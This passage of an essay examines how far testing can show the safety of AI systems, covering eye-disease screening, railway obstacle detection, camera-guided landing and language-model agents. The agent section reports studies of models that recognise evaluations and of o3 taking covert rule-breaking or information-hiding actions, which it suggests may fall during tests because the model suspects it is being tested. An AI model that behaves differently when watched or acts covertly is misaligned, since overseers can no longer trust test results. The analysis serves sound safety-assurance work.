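*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports such a study. A pivotal trial is the main study behind an application for approval. This one enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and a specialist reading centre supplied the correct diagnoses from more detailed images than the software received. The software detected 87.2 per cent of the cases (its sensitivity), above the trial's stated endpoint of 85 per cent, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent,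 so a classifier with a sensitivity somewhat below 85 per cent could easily have produced the same result. By the standard used for a validation target, the trial therefore didn't show a sensitivity above 85 per cent.

Better labels may help more than a larger trial. Suppose 5 per cent of the patients whom experts labelled as diseased are in fact healthy, and the classifier correctly clears nine out of ten of them. Its sensitivity is really 90 per cent, but in the trial it appears to be

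0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

With 280 cases, the classifier now has about an 11 per cent chance of passing instead of 80 per cent. The manufacturer would need about 7,700 cases to restore the 80 per cent chance without correcting the labels. Having several experts judge each image can reduce labelling mistakes, but the experts may disagree about what counts as disease in borderline cases.

A good result at one hospital may also fail to carry over to another. The National Academies committee describes imaging systems that developers train at a university hospital and then use on a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. If a classifier finds 95 per cent of cases at the university hospital and 75 per cent at a rural one, a trial that draws three quarters of its cases from the university hospital and the rest from the rural one gives 90 per cent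 overall. A test at the rural hospital with about 90 diseased cases would have an 80 per cent chance of showing that sensitivity there is below 85 per cent. Local checks of this size are feasible for a hospital group, whereas most of the tests in road driving are not feasible.

Updates need fresh evidence too. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, manufacturers can get the FDA's approval in advance for planned changes. The manufacturer describes the changes, specifies how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make updates within that plan without a new application for each one. Draft guidance from January 2025 extends the FDA's recommendations to the whole life of an AI device, including its performance after release. A manufacturer that retrains its classifier four times a year and wants 280 new diseased cases each time needs 1,120 a year.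 Collecting that many is manageable for a common disease but may be impossible for a rare one.

### Railway obstacle detection

A freight train without staff on board needs a system that recognises people, vehicles and fallen trees on the track. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, estimate the risk for low-speed trains in five steps. They begin with single detection channels, based on either neural networks or conventional image processing, and end with three dual-channel modules and a voter that combines their results. They use statistical tests to gather evidence about misclassification, and a probabilistic model of the design to determine how errors in the parts affect the whole. They conclude that high confidence in the detection function is possible even with realistic uncertainty about the learned software.

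Their final model assumes that the three modules are independent, which matters as much here as it does for a car's redundant channels. Suppose the train proceeds only if all three modules report a clear track, and each module misses one obstacle in 1,000. Showing this for all three, with 95 per cent confidence overall, takes about 4,100 obstacles per module without a miss, many of which engineers could stage on a test line. If the modules fail independently, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion encounters. But if one miss in 100 has a cause that affects all three, such as thick mist or a dark object in a tunnel, they jointly miss one in 100,000. Testing that joint rate directly would take about 300,000 obstacles.

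Trains have advantages over cars. The operator can map every curve, tunnel and signal on the route, and can keep the same software for a long time. A needless stop is also much less dangerous than on a motorway, because signalling keeps other trains at a distance. Engineers can therefore let any one module stop the train and accept more false alarms. But nobody can list everything that people may leave on a track. Engineers can probably show a moderate miss rate for specified kinds of obstacle, while showing a very low rate for all obstacles depends on the argument that the modules are independent.

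### Landing an aircraft by camera

A vision-based landing system finds the runway in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it. If an error could cause a crash, the system must meet the requirement of about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Assuming one-hour flights with one landing each, demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion landings without a failure. Airlines worldwide make roughly 40 million flights a year, so it would take about 75 years of all their flights to reach that number.

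Aviation has never tested ordinary software to this level either. Rushby explains that developers instead satisfy a list of objectives for their development process, and the list in DO-178B, the guideline in force when he wrote, grows with the severity of a possible failure:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Associated failure rate per hour | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
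| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |

Rushby doubts that eight more objectives can account for a hundredfold reduction in the failure rate, or that one further objective can account for the next hundredfold reduction. He prefers to treat the process as evidence that the software may have no faults. As with the stop-sign detector, nobody can believe that a network that recognises runways in rain, glare and snow may have no faults, so its developers can use neither this argument nor a direct test.

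The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", a development process that adds requirements for the training data, the training and the trained model. In its concept papers on machine learning, EASA anticipated limits on the use of learned components at levels A and B until there was more experience with the technology. In November 2025 it published a first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, which covers AI that assists people or works with them and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A camera system that advises a pilot fits this approach much better than one that lands an airliner by itself.

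Developers can still do part of the validation by testing. If 100 aircraft each land eight times a day with the camera system running but not steering, they collect 300,000 landings in about a year. Precise positioning equipment can supply the correct answers to compare with the system's output. If the system makes no dangerous errors, developers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its dangerous error rate is below 10⁻⁵ per landing, as long as the software stays the same and the flights represent the intended airports and weather.

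A simple monitor could in theory close the remaining gap of four orders of magnitude. The calculation is the same as for the car's safe-stop program, and Rushby cites a proof that justifies it. If the camera system's failure rate is 10⁻⁵, an assessor would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the monitor has no fault. Aviation guidelines already suggest a similar division, with a level C system performing the function and a level A monitor checking it.

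The monitor also needs its own reliable measurement of the aircraft's position. Many large airports have radio landing equipment that provides one, but aircraft landing there hardly need the camera. The camera is most useful at small airfields without this equipment, where the monitor has the least to compare it with.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as changing code, sending messages or making purchases. To show that an agent takes at most one seriously harmful action per million tasks, its developer would need to run 3 million tasks with no such action. If each task takes an hour, 10,000 copies running at the same time would finish in about 12 days, much faster than a comparable test of physical vehicles.

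Judging the results is harder. At five minutes per task, reviewers would need 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work for one person. Developers can use another language model as a judge, but then they have to find out how many harmful actions it misses. People will also often disagree about what the agent should have done. An agent that deletes files to free disk space may be following its instructions or exceeding them, depending on what the user meant.

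Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use far fewer tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, rather than waiting for one to appear. They can calculate this probability for a specific text from the model's output probabilities, even if it is far too small for the text ever to appear in a test. They then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities, much as engineers use near misses to estimate the risk of collisions.

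If *p* is the highest probability one expects to find among *n* queries, their method assumes that −ln(−ln *p*) grows in a straight line with ln *n*. In practice this means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of *p* by the same proportion. In an invented example where the exponent shrinks by a third each time, the numbers are:

| Queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
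|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2 × 10⁻² | Forecast |

A developer who only read the first 1,000 answers would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is that a million queries will include at least one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for several kinds of undesirable behaviour, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

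That is a large saving, but it requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as real ones. When users share a trick for getting round the model's restrictions, the distribution of real queries changes within days. The developer must also specify the behaviour in advance, so a forecast of whether the model will give instructions for making a poison does not cover whether it will delete files.

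The method also assumes that the model treats a test query as it would a real one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to see whether they could tell the difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on agent tasks than on ordinary conversations.

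A model's ability to recognise a test biases the results only if the model then behaves differently. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) present evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers made such reasoning more prominent, covert actions became rarer, and when they suppressed it, covert actions became more common. So recognition may account for part of the improvement, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

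A simple model shows how much this can cost. If the agent recognises a share *r* of the tests and never misbehaves in those, then *n* clean tests at 95 per cent confidence support only the claim

failure rate in unrecognised situations ≤ 3.0 / (n(1 − r))

With 3,000 clean tests and no recognition, the limit is one in 1,000. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of the tests, only 300 provide evidence, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The developer also has to know *r*, the share of tests the agent recognises. Counting how often the agent mentions a test in its reasoning gives at best a minimum for *r*, because the agent can react to a clue without writing about it.

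A test can also lead the developer to overestimate the risk, because a model that treats a situation as fictional may do something it would not do with real money or real files. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but no more accurate.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by a large international expert group, lists test recognition among the reasons why testing before release has become harder. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying tasks from real use. They can also count harmful actions after release, but this exposes users to the risk and is of little use if the next version arrives within months. Neither approach gives developers the assurance reactor engineers have that their software handles a simulated emergency and a real one in the same way if the inputs are the same.

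### The cases compared

The last column gives the standard that testing or proof seems able to reach if done well. The table includes road vehicles for comparison.

| System | How often it acts | Test speed | Right answer | Conditions | Changes | Same when tested | Standard within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Rarely | Fast | Known | Engineers can list them | Rare | Yes | 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99% confidence |
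| Collision-avoidance network | Repeatedly in each encounter | Proof replaces sampling | Known for stated properties | Five bounded numbers | Rare | Yes | Stated properties for all inputs, but no collision rate |
| Medical image classifier | Once per patient | Fast once images exist | Experts sometimes disagree | Differ between hospitals | Planned updates | Yes | Sensitivity above 85% where tested |
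| Railway obstacle detection | Constantly, but obstacles are rare | Moderate | Known for staged obstacles | Route known, obstacles open | Rare | Yes | About one miss in 1,000 per module for specified obstacles |
| Vision-based landing | Many images per landing | Slow in real flight | Known with positioning equipment | Runways known, weather varies | Rare | Yes | About 10⁻⁵ per landing, far from 10⁻⁹ per hour |
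| Road vehicles | Constantly | Slow | Crashes are visible, many perception errors are not | Open | Frequent | Largely | Injury rates after release, but not very low death rates before it |
| Language-model agents | Constantly | Fast | Often disputed | Open | Frequent | Doubtful | Rates of specified behaviour, if tests are realistic |

The medical classifier has worse labels and less predictable conditions than the landing system, yet it can meet its standard because that standard is much easier. A missed case of eye disease may still be caught at the next screening, whereas a wrong runway position can kill everyone on board. Low ratings in several columns therefore don't rule out a claim if the claim is modest enough.

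Testers can make up for a small sample or a slow test by making a weaker claim, but this doesn't completely solve the problem for the agents. If a system acts differently when it recognises a test, even a claim of one failure in 100 may be wrong.

### How ISO and IEC class AI technologies

Standards bodies approach the matter from another side. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on AI and functional safety, asks how far existing safety standards apply to a given AI technology. (Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system carrying out its functions correctly.) It has three classes:

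| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the required properties |
| III | Existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify a sufficient set of additional methods |

A separate scale describes how a product uses the technology. At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop one. At level C it has no safety function but may affect one indirectly, and at level D it cannot affect one because other measures keep it separate. Levels A and B are subdivided by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. Class and usage level together determine what a developer has to do. ISO and IEC planned to follow the informative report with a specification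 that developers can apply, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples.

This scheme partly agrees with the six features. A small network with five meaningful inputs could plausibly belong to class I or II, because engineers can state and prove properties of it. Image networks fit class II when additional data checks, tests and monitors are sufficient. A general language-model agent that controls a safety function seems to belong to class III, because nobody has a complete set of methods for dealing with its open-ended tasks and the possibility that it recognises tests. These assignments are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably classify a particular product differently.

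The classes describe which engineering evidence is available, and the six features describe which failure rate a test can demonstrate. A developer needs to know both. An assessor might put image networks of the same design in class II whether they screen eyes or find runways. A few hundred diseased cases can support the claim for eye screening, but no feasible number of landings can support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for runway finding. A network in a reactor protection system could complete 46,000 tests as easily as conventional software, but engineers might still lack the methods to justify its design.

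If a conventional system can reliably prevent every dangerous action of an AI, the AI's usage level moves from A towards D, and it no longer needs an extremely low failure rate. For example, a warehouse operator could let a learned planner choose a robot's route while a simple circuit cuts the power whenever someone opens the gate to the robot's enclosure. The planner could then be wrong once a day without endangering anyone, as long as the robot cannot do harm from inside the closed enclosure.
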